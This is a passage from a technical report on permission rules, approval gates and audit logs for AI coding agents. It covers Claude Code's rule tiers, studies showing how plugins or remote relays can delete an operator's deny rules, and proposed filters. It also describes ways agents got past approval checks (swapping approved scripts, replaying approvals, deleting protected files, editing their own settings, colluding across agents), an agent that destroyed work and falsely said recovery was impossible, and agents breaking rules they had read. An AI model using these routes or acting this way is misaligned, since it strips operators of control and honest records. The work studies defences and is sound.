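| NordLayer, settings file | No, the assistant exposed existing secrets | The engineer approved the use of one token | NordLayer's monitoring | The assistant recommended replacing the secrets |
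| NordLayer, Confluence | Yes, a new API token | Apparently only the employee | NordLayer's monitoring | TechRadar reports no reversal |
| Hugging Face | Yes, by agents, at both companies | Nobody | Hugging Face's monitoring, then an alert at OpenAI | Both companies replaced credentials and rebuilt systems, and OpenAI removed 22 accounts |

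## Coding agents: permission rules that parties other than the operator can change

In most of the 2026 incidents, nobody approved the harmful step. Coding agents, however, usually ask before running a command that no stored rule covers, and the person who answers can often save the answer as a new rule. An operator can also let a plugin or a remote service answer. A coding agent's permission rules are therefore a trust store that changes during ordinary work, and parties other than the operator may also change it.

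### Allow, ask and deny rules

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes the allow, deny and ask rules in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Ask rules always produce a prompt for approval. Each rule names a tool and usually a pattern. A developer might allow every command that starts with "npm run test", which runs a project's tests, and deny reading ".env", a file that often holds passwords and keys. If no rule covers a shell command, Claude Code normally prompts for approval unless the command belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands.

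The harness enforces these rules, so they still apply when a planted instruction has misled the model. By contrast, a project instruction not to read ".env" only influences what the model attempts.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a developer's personal settings deny a command and the project's settings allow it, Claude Code blocks the command. Several people can therefore write rules without coordinating, because one person's allow rule can't override another's restriction. For symbolic links (files that point to other files), an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

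This order makes deleting a deny rule a powerful change. Adding an allow rule can't override a deny rule that covers the same action, but once someone deletes the deny rule, an existing allow rule or a single approval may be enough to permit the action.

Claude Code's deny rules on files cover the agent's own file tools and familiar shell commands, but not a script that opens the file directly. The operator can block such scripts too by turning on the sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and websites that shell commands can reach. The sandbox's limits come partly from the same permission rules, so changing a rule can also change what the sandbox blocks.

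### Who can write each tier

Claude Code keeps its rules in several places, or tiers, and applies them together. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with findings from *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which examined the program itself.

| Tier | Where its rules apply | Who normally writes it | Can an answer to a prompt change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | Wherever an organisation deploys it | An administrator | No |
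| User | One developer's work in every project | The developer | Yes |
| Project | Everyone who works on the project | Anyone who can change the shared project files | Yes |
| Local | One developer's work in one project | The developer | Yes |
| Session | The current session | The developer, or whoever answers prompts | Yes |

Developers can also pass settings on the command line when they start a session, and answers can't change those either.

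Teams need to take the most care with Claude Code's project-level permission rules, because these are shared along with the code. If a colleague adds a broad allow rule to the shared settings file, everyone's agent can do more without asking for permission. Whoever reviews that change is approving a trust entry, which may appear among many code edits. An administrator can prevent this with a managed setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in the user and project files.

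### Who may answer a prompt

The operator can answer a prompt in the terminal. Fei and colleagues list four other routes for answering it: a plugin's hook (a small program or service that Claude Code calls at set moments), a handler for unattended sessions, an application with Claude Code built in, and a remote front end such as a phone app. They call anyone who answers by one of these routes an answering party.

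Delegating answers is often sensible. A developer can leave a long job running and approve commands from a phone, and a security plugin may check commands more consistently than a tired person would, as long as it works. But according to Anthropic's reference page for hooks, most actions still go ahead by default when a hook crashes or times out, subject to the remaining rules. An operator who relies on a hook for security can set it to block the action instead.

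Anthropic documents that deny rules still apply after a hook allows an action, so a party that answers permission prompts should have less authority than the operator. But Fei and colleagues found that such a party could use its answer to change the operator's stored rules, which let it administer the policy.

An answer to a permission prompt can include a rule change, for the harmless purpose of letting someone choose "always allow" from another device. Claude Code makes the change itself, so it becomes a confused deputy when the party answering has no right to edit the rules. Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to a check that examined the form of a proposed change but not what it would permit.

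The finding matters more for a remote service whose only connection to the operator's machine is the prompts it answers than for a plugin that runs code on that machine, which already has the operator's privileges and could probably edit the settings file directly. The remote service may already be able to alter a command it approves, but the sandbox confines that command and the approval covers only one request. A changed rule can weaken the sandbox and stay in force after the service disconnects. In tests with two current Claude models, the operator's restriction disappeared in all 24 runs in which the answer included a rule change, and in none of the 24 in which it included only an approval.

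### The denied set

Fei and colleagues work out which changes a harness can safely accept by starting from what the operator wants to keep. Let *R* be a policy, a collection of rules that several checks may read, including the permission check and the sandbox. The denied set *M*(*R*) contains every action that at least one of these checks refuses under *R*, along with the check that refuses it. If *R* denies reading the secrets file and pushing code to the shared repository, *M*(*R*) contains both actions.

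A run begins with the operator's own policy, *R*₀. Each answer may propose a change, and a filter in the harness either applies the change or discards it. The filter is safe if every policy *R* that any series of answers can produce satisfies

*M*(*R*) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀)

The symbol ⊇ means "contains all of". Everything the operator denied at the start must stay denied, no matter how many parties answer or in what order. Those parties may add their own restrictions.

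This is a stronger condition than Anthropic's documented guarantee, which is that Claude Code checks each action against the rules in force at that moment. Claude Code can meet that guarantee for every action even while rules are being removed. An operator who writes a deny rule presumably expects the stronger condition, but Anthropic could fairly reply that it never promised that.

A harness designer has an easier problem than the general safety question of Harrison and colleagues, because the designer chooses which changes to accept. If the harness rejects every change that would remove anything from the denied set, no sequence of accepted changes can remove anything from it, and nobody has to predict the sequence.

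The filter has to account for every check that uses the rules. An extra allow rule is harmless in Claude Code's permission check, where deny rules override allow rules. The sandbox, however, treats some allow rules as a list of places that commands may reach, so the same rule can lift a restriction there even if the filter protects every deny rule.

### Without a record of who wrote each rule

Claude Code stores each permission rule as a line of text and doesn't record who wrote it. Fei and colleagues compared deleting a deny rule through an answer with deleting it through a script on the operator's machine. The resulting settings files were the same, and the session logs had the same 87 fields. Someone investigating afterwards could see that the rule was missing, but not who had removed it.

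Fei and colleagues prove that a harness without authorship records can safely accept a change only if every action that is currently denied stays denied. If *M*(*R*) is the set of actions that policy *R* denies, and *R*′ is the policy after the change, the condition is *M*(*R*′) ⊇ *M*(*R*). The proof relies on the fact that the operator could have written any list of rules. A filter that checks only the list has the same information whether the operator or a plugin wrote a particular deny rule, so if it lets a plugin delete its own rule, it also lets the plugin delete the same rule when the operator wrote it. The condition is also sufficient, so a filter that accepts exactly these changes is safe.

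A filter can apply this bound by looking only at the proposed change, but if it also reads the existing rules, it can accept some harmless deletions. For example, a rule against pushing to one branch is redundant if another rule denies all pushes. Confirming that a rule is redundant is quick when the patterns use a single kind of wildcard (a symbol that stands for other text). With two or more kinds, the problem is coNP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Claude Code's file rules use three kinds. A practical filter could use a quick test that misses some redundant rules, and refuse the deletion whenever the test can't confirm that the rule is redundant.

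### With a record of who wrote each rule

If the harness records who wrote each rule, it can let each party remove its own restrictions and nobody else's. It accepts a change from party *b* only if, for every other party *a*, *M*(*R*ₐ) doesn't shrink, where *R*ₐ is the set of rules that *a* wrote. A simpler version refuses any change from *b* that would delete or replace a rule *b* didn't write. This blocks a few harmless edits, but the harness never has to compare patterns.

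The parties named in the record must not be able to change it, since a plugin that could relabel the operator's rules as its own could then delete them. The record also helps only with checks where one party's deny rule still applies despite another party's allow rule. In the sandbox's list of permitted websites, one party's addition lifts the restriction for everyone, regardless of who is recorded as making it. The harness has to refuse such additions or take the list from a source that no answer can change, such as the managed tier.

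### One operator and two plugins

Suppose an operator forbids a coding agent to read the secrets file. A security plugin adds a rule against downloading files from the internet, and a release plugin adds a rule against pushing code while a new version is in testing. The starting denied set contained only the first of these actions, and the current one contains all three. When testing ends, the release plugin sends a request to remove its rule.

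That removal would be safe, because reading the secrets file would remain denied and the operator never denied pushing. But without authorship records, the harness can't determine whether the operator wrote all three rules. It has to refuse the removal, and pushing stays blocked until the operator edits the settings by hand.

The outcome of this and other requests depends on what the harness records:

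| Request | No record of authors | Record of the operator's rules only | Record of every author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release plugin removes its own rule against pushing | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| The release plugin removes the security plugin's rule against downloads | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Either plugin removes the operator's rule on the secrets file | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The security plugin adds a rule against installing software | Accept | Accept | Accept |

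The middle column is safe for the operator but does not protect the security plugin from the release plugin. Most operators who install a security plugin would probably want the last column.

The harness must protect each author's rules separately, not only their combined effect. If the operator and the release plugin both deny reading the secrets file, removing either rule alone permits nothing new. A harness that checks only whether a removal would permit something new could therefore let the plugin remove the operator's rule and later withdraw its own, leaving neither rule in place.

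Who wrote a rule also matters when the operator uninstalls a plugin. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, labels each extension's rules with the extension's name and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops. Claude Code can't do this safely, because a plugin's rule may be identical to one the operator wrote.

### When a saved answer outranks a deny rule

An operator can lose a restriction even when nobody deletes a rule. When someone answers "always" to a permission prompt, many harnesses save an allow rule that covers more than the command in the prompt, such as every command with the same first word. The saved rule may override a deny rule in systems that rank their rules, but not in the permission check of Claude Code and other systems where deny rules always take precedence.

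Fei and colleagues prove that saving a party's answer as a rule is safe for every set of operator deny rules in exactly two cases. Either the saved rule ranks no higher than the lowest-ranked deny rule, with ties going to the deny rule, or it covers only the command that the party approved.

Gemini CLI allows a precise test of the theorem. If the operator has turned on saving across sessions, an "always" answer becomes an allow rule with priority 950, in a tier where the operator's rules can go up to 999. An "always" answer to "git tag", which labels a version of the code, also allows "git push", which publishes it. The theorem predicts that a deny rule for "git push" in that tier will hold only at priority 950 or above. In the tests, the denied command ran in all six runs at each of the five lower priorities tried, and in none at 950 or above. An "always" answer can override the operator's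 deny rule in this way even if the operator answers every prompt personally.

In simulations of 5,000 runs for each method of resolving rule conflicts, the operator lost a restriction to broad saved rules in 2,567 runs when the latest matching rule applied and in 2,591 when rules were ranked by priority. The operator lost none when deny rules always took precedence. Saving only the exact command was safe under all three methods but led to more prompts.

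### Thirteen designs in ten systems

Fei and colleagues used their results to predict which existing system designs would preserve an operator's restrictions. Most of the systems are coding agents or tools for building them. Progent is a research system for limiting agents' privileges, and Koishi is a chatbot framework.

| Design | What another party can change | Do the operator's restrictions survive? |
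|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default answers | Rules outside the protected tiers | No |
| Claude Code, managed tier | Nothing | Yes |
| Claude Code, an unused session-only mode | Additions for the current session | Yes |
| Gemini CLI, extensions | Their own deny and ask rules | Yes |
| Progent | Changes that a solver confirms are narrower | Yes |
| Goose, connected application | The permission level of a tool | No |
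| Copilot SDK, host application | The set of denied rules | No |
| VS Code's Copilot agent, saved answers | Allow rules, which deny rules override | Yes |
| Codex, saved answers | Allow rules, with the strictest match deciding | In the permission check, but not in the sandbox |
| opencode 1.19, saved answers | Broad allow rules, with the latest match deciding | No |
| Gemini CLI, saved answers | Broad allow rules with priority 950 | Only deny rules that rank at least as high |
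| DeepSeek Harness, plugins | The approval service itself | No |
| Koishi, plugins | The program that checks a permission | No |

All thirteen predictions matched what Fei and colleagues observed. They ran nine of the designs and checked the other four against source code or a formal model. They wrote down five of the predictions before running the systems, so those five matches are stronger evidence than the other eight. The failures are too varied to attribute to one company's mistake. Gemini CLI appears once as a safe design and once as an unsafe one because it treats extensions and saved answers differently.

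An operator can also avoid the problem by not delegating. In five other coding agents that Fei and colleagues examined, including Cline and aider, only the operator can answer prompts.

### How many tools use this power

A relay forwards an agent's prompts to a phone, web page or chat. Fei and colleagues examined 70 relays for Claude Code, including Anthropic's own Remote Control and open-source tools above a popularity threshold. In 37 of them, the remote side could send only a decision. Another 25 let the remote side choose among rule changes that Claude Code or the relay had proposed. Five forwarded rule changes written on the remote side, including changes that removed restrictions. For the remaining three, the code didn't show what the remote side could send.

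Remote Control, one of the five, lets someone continue a session from Anthropic's website or mobile app, so the party answering is whoever controls the operator's account there. An organisation that doesn't need Remote Control can switch it off.

Plugins almost never change permission rules when they answer a prompt. Of 2,227 plugins that Fei and colleagues downloaded from Anthropic's community marketplace, 253 had a hook that could answer a prompt, but only two sent rule changes, and both chose from changes that Claude Code had suggested. Restricting what an answer may change would therefore inconvenience very few plugin users, but banning outside answers altogether would break many plugins, including some that enforce security rules.

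### The proposed repair

All the answer routes in Claude Code lead to one step that applies and saves rule changes, and Fei and colleagues put their filter there. The filter stops an answering party from deleting or replacing deny rules. If an allow rule would widen the sandbox, the filter either refuses it or keeps it for the current session only, since the sandbox doesn't read session rules. Other "always allow" answers work as before.

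If the filter refuses a change, it refuses the whole answer, including any approval of the command, because the answering party might have approved the command only on condition that the rule changed too.

On two patched versions of Claude Code, the operator's rules and the sandbox held in all 42 test runs, and legitimate changes still went through. In 20,000 simulated runs with random rule changes, filters that followed the bounds lost none of the operator's restrictions. A filter that protected only deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs, and Claude Code's existing behaviour lost a restriction in more than half. Because the changes were random, these figures are useful for comparing the filters but are weak evidence of how often operators lose restrictions in practice. Fei and colleagues ran their tests on Linux and have not yet repeated the sandbox tests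 on macOS.

They report no response from Anthropic, and the behaviour was still present in version 2.1.327, the latest when they wrote. Anthropic (2026) lists no addition or change in its changelog for 14 October to 10 November that stops an answer from removing a deny rule, though some limit answering parties in other ways. In cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, a hook's approval can no longer change the permission mode, which determines how much the agent may do without asking. Remote Control clients can no longer move a session to another folder. The opencode project's security policy describes its permission system as a convenience and not a security boundary, but the project's development version now saves answers in a safe way.

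Until Claude Code has such a filter, operators can keep important deny rules in the managed tier or in a settings file that they pass on the command line. They can also use managed settings to lock the list of websites the sandbox may reach.

### Agents that can edit their own settings

A coding agent may be able to change its own permission rules without anyone answering a prompt, because the rules are stored in files and the agent is built to edit files. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some coding agents could write to the file that held their own approval settings.

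Claude Code's file tools ask before editing the operator's settings files. Since 30 October 2026 they have also asked before editing the local copy of settings that an organisation manages from Anthropic's servers. Claude Code skips these prompts in the mode that bypasses all permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines where the agent can't cause damage. In ordinary modes, an approved script might still edit the settings without using the file tools, so the sandbox matters here too.

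Claude Code supports extensions called mods, which Claude can write itself. According to Anthropic, since a change on 9 November, a mod's own tool calls no longer trigger a prompt, even if the operator has written an ask rule for them. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. In two of the more permissive modes, mods that Claude writes also turn on without a prompt. An operator who relied on ask rules to supervise a mod now needs deny rules.

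### Are saved rules worth the risk?

Saved rules exist because people tire of constant prompts. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a software vendor's guide, cites Anthropic as finding that developers approve 93% of prompts without careful review. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. Still, a developer who has approved the same test command thirty times is unlikely to read the next prompt closely, and that prompt may be for something else.

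The risk of a rule depends on how much it permits, which is easy to misjudge, and how long it lasts. Anthropic warns that a rule for "devbox run", which starts other programs, also permits whatever command follows it, including one that deletes the project. Even a rule that allows only running tests permits any code in the test files, which the agent can usually edit. Yang and colleagues found that hostile text in a repository can lead an agent to request lasting rules far broader than its task requires, so an agent's requests are not a reliable guide to what it needs.

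Limiting a permission rule to one session adds few prompts compared with making it permanent. If an agent runs the tests 40 times in a session, a rule that lasts for the session removes 39 of the 40 prompts. A permanent rule saves one more prompt in each later session, but it also remains after the developer has forgotten it and the project has changed. By default, when a user chooses "don't ask again" in Claude Code, the approval lasts for the rest of the session for file edits, but permanently within that project for a shell command. The reverse would arguably be safer, since a shell command can do more damage than most edits.

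Permanent rules seem reasonable for exact commands that the operator uses every day, preferably inside a sandbox. Answers from anyone else need to last only for the session. The developer will have to approve some commands again the next morning, but may have more time to read them then.

### The five questions applied to permission rules

Someone has to notice a change before it can be reversed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code makes timestamped backups of its configuration files but keeps only the five most recent, so a few routine changes could push out the last good copy. Operators can set up a hook that runs when a configuration file changes and can block the change, unless it is to managed settings. They should test whether the hook catches a change that arrives with an answer. A copy of the settings under version control, where the agent cannot access it, would provide a longer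 history.

| | Operator's "always allow" answer | Rule change in another party's answer | The same change under the proposed repair | Managed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Claude Code, based on the agent's command | The answering party | The answering party | An administrator |
| Who approves? | The operator | Nobody else | A filter, which refuses changes that could lift a restriction | The administrator, or whoever else the organisation requires |
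| Who carries it out? | Claude Code | Claude Code | Claude Code, after the filter's check | The administrator |
| What is the record? | The saved rule, without an author | The changed settings, without an author | The same, unless the harness also records authors | The managed settings |
| How can it be undone? | Deleting the rule | Restoring the earlier settings, if someone notices | Deleting any rule that the answer added | A further change by the administrator |

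## An experiment in separating proposal, approval and execution

The filter proposed for Claude Code protects the agent's rules, and a bound approval prevents later changes to a single action. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) divides the work of proposing, approving, executing and auditing an action among four components, then measures how many harmful actions still get through. Jing is an independent researcher who built both the system and the test, and the paper is a preprint.

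### Four roles and three verdicts

A planner drafts each action. A policy gate compares it with a file of 17 rules and returns a verdict. An executor, which holds the privileges needed to act, rechecks the approval and runs the action. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, but plays no part in deciding whether an action runs. The gate is ordinary code, not a language model, so its verdict on an action doesn't depend on which model proposed it.

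"Allow" lets the action run. "Deny" stops it unless someone explicitly overrides the refusal. "Ask" refers it to a person. If no one answers within a fixed time, the system closes the request as denied, without attributing the decision to anyone. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a similar gate that converts each action to a standard form, then permits, defers or denies it.

The gate, the policy file, the log and the auditor sit outside the area where the agent can write, so it can't widen its own permissions or rewrite the record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) argues that planning, authorising, making and recording a change need separate parties, because otherwise the planner vouches for its own actions. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent that destroyed months of work during a freeze on changes. The agent claimed that recovery was impossible, but a restore worked. Its account was the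 only record of what had happened.

### From request to execution

An agent can submit an action to the gate as a shell command or as a typed request. A typed request names one operation from a fixed list, with full file paths and arguments. Many different shell commands can perform the same deletion, and a gate that matches text has to recognise all of them. The gate can read the target of a typed request directly.

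Suppose an agent wants to run a script that deletes old reports, and the policy requires a person's approval for scripts of this kind:

1. The agent saves the script and submits a typed request that names the file.
2. The gate checks the request against the policy, returns "ask", and records a digest of the file. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's bytes, and in practice any edit changes it.
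3. A person reads the script and approves it.
4. The executor finds the approval, recalculates the digest from the file as it now stands, and confirms that the approval is unused.
5. The executor runs the script and records that the approval is spent.
6. The auditor later checks the log for unresolved entries.

### One file, one run

Jing's first version checked the digest of the request but not of the file, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents under the same name, and run the replacement. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. The main benchmark included 31 cases of post-approval changes and related attacks, and making the executor check the file's bytes raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The two versions differed in nothing else, so this is one of the clearest results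 in the paper.

An old approval can be unsafe to reuse even if the script's digest still matches. A script that deleted old reports one month may have the same bytes the next month, when the folder holds reports that someone still needs. A later version of the system allowed such reuse and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to replay an approval. Making each approval valid for only one use raised this to 100%. The executor records the use itself, so a failure elsewhere in the system can't leave a used approval valid.

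Both conditions fit in one line. Let *d* be the digest that the gate recorded, *H*(*b*) the digest of the bytes *b* now in the file, *a* the approval, and *U* the set of approvals already used. The executor may run the file only if

*H*(*b*) = *d* and *a* ∉ *U*

The symbol ∉ means "is not in". After the run, the executor adds *a* to *U*. The file must also stay unchanged between the check and the run, so the executor should work from a copy the agent can't edit.

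*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent design from Amazon that also ties approval to exact bytes. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building a program, but only a person can approve it. The system records a digest of the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls, and stores it where no agent session can write. If the digest didn't cover the scripts, an approved Makefile could call one that the agent can still change.

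In L3M, an approved Makefile can run repeatedly until someone edits it, although the model can't supply arguments. This suits a build that a developer runs twenty times a day, since its effects should be much the same each time, but it would be a poor rule for deleting files or issuing keys. In either design, a person can approve a file without understanding it, because the digest proves only that the file is the one they approved.

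### Results of the benchmark

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a disguised dangerous operation past the gate, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing tested eight variants of the system on them, from direct execution with no checks to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox.

The main measure, attack success, is the share of disguised operations that the system permits. It excludes five operations that could never have run, so the share is usually out of 117. An "ask" verdict counts as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone might approve its own request. A system in which an attentive person answers these requests should permit fewer disguised operations.

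| Variant | Disguised operations permitted | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Text-matching gate | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full architecture with the check on file bytes | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

A simple text-matching gate therefore achieved more than half of the total reduction. The full architecture blocked 15 more attacks, but it added several features at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Evidence for typed requests is especially limited. The variant that accepted only typed requests permitted 22.2% of disguised operations, but only 18 of the attacks could be tested on it.

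Even with the sandbox, the system permitted nearly a quarter of the openly dangerous operations. Some of these were presumably "ask" verdicts that a person would have refused, but the figure doesn't show how many.

The gate itself refused no legitimate task. All six refusals in the final variant occurred because the gate's limits did not match the sandbox's. For instance, the gate let the agent write to the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the working directory. An operator could probably avoid some of these refusals by aligning the two sets of limits. With only 54 legitimate tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

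Jing froze the test cases before evaluating any version of the system, so later changes to the cases could not inflate the results. But Jing then fixed faults the benchmark had exposed and tested the repaired system on the same cases. New attacks written by someone else might succeed more often. All the tests also ran on a single Windows machine.

Running the tests exposed faults that reviewing the design had missed. One programming error made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The system converted each error into a refusal, so the broken feature looked like strict security.

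### The sandbox's share

Adding the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 disguised operations that had passed the other checks. Jing acknowledges that it would be misleading to credit the four roles with the whole reduction. An operator who adopted the gate but ran the agent without a sandbox should expect a rate closer to the 30.8%.

The 7.7% figure comes from a program that predicts what the sandbox would do. To check this figure, Jing ran 94 of the disguised operations through the real sandbox. Only 66 gave a usable test, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close partly by coincidence, because the program also expected five operations to have an effect, but none of them were the five that did.

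A separate comparison, with the real sandbox on and off, gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Of 88 operations, 45 ran only with the sandbox off, and none ran only with it on.

The real sandbox also failed to block some deletions outside the agent's working area. It blocked writing there, but it blocked deletion only on the same disk volume, and one test deleted a file on another volume with no error or warning. This weakens the assumption that the gate and policy file are safe from the agent, because an agent that can't edit a file may still be able to delete it. If the policy file disappears, the gate should refuse everything. But the system responded safely to only 87.5% of the fault tests, which included missing and corrupted policy files, so that fallback isn't fully reliable either.

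During the first attempt to run without the sandbox, two test operations reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the loss, and Jing restored the file. In this system, the separation between the agent and its gate depended largely on the sandbox.

### Telling the model to ask

Instructing a model to seek approval was a poor substitute for this machinery. Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

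These figures make the models look more disobedient than they were. Jing again counts "ask" as permission, although the instruction required asking. This is partly why GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on dangerous operations, since it refused nothing but asked for approval in about a third of all its calls. A measure of obedience would count only the dangerous operations that a model approved outright, which the headline results don't report separately. The models also judged written commands, and they may behave differently in the middle of a task.

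The variation between runs is stronger evidence against relying on the models. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An operator who saw a model refuse a dangerous command couldn't count on it to refuse the same command again.

Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised operations, and the sandboxed system permitted 9 of 117. The models' scores aren't directly comparable with the gate's because the models were tested on a smaller sample of cases, but the gap is large enough that different sampling is unlikely to explain all of it.

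In other experiments, agents broke rules they had read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed 12 open models in simulated workplaces where completing the task required overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. The harness kept prompting each agent until it finished. Nearly all violations came after the rule had appeared in the agent's material, and in most of the runs examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents acting for patients, agents read the guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs but still often acted without consent.

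Better wording may help with a different problem, needless requests for approval. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports a test in which two fairly small models received a more accurate sentence about when approval was necessary. In the first round, needless requests fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 episodes. Unauthorised actions didn't change significantly in that round or in a larger follow-up.

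Instructions do have some effect. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that some models treated a regulation in their instructions as binding almost regardless of phrasing, while others were sensitive to details. Gemini 3 Flash always complied with one firmly worded rule, but its compliance fell to 34% when the instructions mentioned a low penalty, and returned to 100% with strong enforcement. Writing the instruction is still sensible because it takes little effort and may prevent some mistakes, but an operator can't rely on it to block a forbidden action.

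*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) provides some independent support for enforcement outside the model. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, its checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Between 75% and 92% of authorised scenarios remained usable, so here too the checks that added safety also prevented some legitimate work.

Like a broker that checks each tool separately, a gate that checks each action separately can miss a harmful combination. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that neither prompting nor ordinary access restrictions can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. To enforce such a rule, the gate needs the task's history as well as the proposed action.

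### When agents approve one another

Separate roles offer little protection if one agent can control several of them. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells governance software, observes that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. For example, one agent may be allowed to draft payments, another to check their format, and a third to submit whatever the second has checked. Each permission looks modest, but together the agents can make payments, a power no one granted them.

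Jing quotes this objection but excludes collusion between agents from the experiment, so the results don't address it. Kovrr suggests putting proposing and approving identities in separate tiers, with no chain of delegation between them. This would stop a proposing agent from creating its own approver, but hostile text could still persuade an approver that reads it.

A useful test of any second agent is whether the action can still happen without it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) calls adding an agent "replication" if the new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone, and "separation" if the action now needs both. (This is Huihao Jing, not the Jing who ran the experiment.) The paper applies this distinction to three coding agents, covering 599 possible outcomes such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project.

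In Codex's two approval modes, 279 outcomes required a second party, either the user or a reviewing model. In Full Access mode, the agent could achieve all 599 alone. When Codex started a sub-agent, it had the same authority as its parent, so this added a second agent but no additional check. OpenCode's "Plan" mode restricts direct file editing, but Chen and colleagues found that the agent could achieve exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary mode because it could still run shell commands. Gemini CLI's optional reviewing model did provide separation, because almost every outcome the system could achieve then required the reviewer as well as whoever had been required before.

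This method counts the parties whose agreement is necessary but doesn't assess their judgement, so a model that approves everything counts as much as a careful person.

In L3M, a second model, which has no tools, judges a risky call after reading the call and the agent's reason for it. If it objects, the agent can use a safer method, withdraw the call or defend it. A person decides only if the two still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues tested this on 37 programming tasks. The reviewer initially accepted about two thirds of the calls. When it objected and the agent defended the call, the reviewer then accepted it about nine times in ten. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls would have gone to a person for a decision.

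Those reversals could mean that the reviewer's first objections were false alarms, or that the agent persuaded it to drop valid ones. The test can't show which, because it measured success on ordinary tasks rather than resistance to attack. The reviewer may also share the agent's weaknesses, since L3M uses the agent's own model as the reviewer unless the operator configures a smaller one. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an additional defence and rely on fixed limits to an agent's authority as the real boundary.

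Each review added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds, without significantly changing how many tasks succeeded. That overhead seems acceptable for screening routine commands. For a new credential or trust entry, the final approval should come from a person or from fixed rules that the agent's arguments can't affect.

### A log that lost entries

Jing's log was complete when the tests ran one after another, but entries disappeared without warning when several processes wrote to it at once. The system lost 9.66% of entries with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and some of the remaining lines were damaged. Lost entries are a problem for investigators, and they might also allow an approval to be used again, because the system checks the log to find out whether an approval has already been used.

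Jing repaired the log by letting only one process write at a time and waiting until each entry was on disk. No entries were lost in five repeated tests with up to eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which is acceptable for records that approvals depend on. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so it needed a separate check to count them.

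L3M avoids the collisions by giving each agent one process that writes the log and receives messages from all the others. L3M stores the record of an action before starting it, so a crash may leave the outcome uncertain but shouldn't leave an action with no record.

A complete log can become slow to search. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce about 50,000 entries within a month or two. At that size, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing then made the search start from the newest entries, which reduced the time to less than one millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, so an attacker might slow the system down by repeatedly presenting very old approvals.

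### The five questions applied to separated roles

None of Jing's four roles is responsible for reversing an approved action. L3M saves a file's old contents before an agent edits it, so an operator can return to an earlier point, but it can't recall code or messages that have already left the machine. Jing also doesn't explain who should approve changes to the policy file, although the main tests used the file's seventh revision.

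| | An "ask" verdict in Jing's system | An approved Makefile in L3M | A call reviewed by a model in L3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | The planner | The agent that edits the file | The agent |
| Who approves? | A person, with silence counting as refusal | A person | A second model, or a person if the two models still disagree |
| Who carries it out? | The executor, after rechecking the file and the approval | The harness, as long as the files stay unchanged | The harness |
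| What is the record? | Log entries for the verdict, the execution and its outcome | A digest that no agent session can change | The agent's log, which only the harness writes |
| How can it be undone? | By hand, from a backup | Any edit withdraws the approval for future runs | Restoring saved files, but not anything already sent elsewhere |

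## Data-sharing agreements: agents that draft the policies that bind them

Jing's experiment kept the policy file out of the agent's reach but left open who should approve changes to it. The same question arises when a company shares data under a policy that is part of a contract with another organisation. Writing these policies takes specialist knowledge, and researchers have built AI agents to draft them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines what can go wrong when an agent drafts rules that agents must then follow, and how far human approval helps.

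### A certificate of origin in a dataspace

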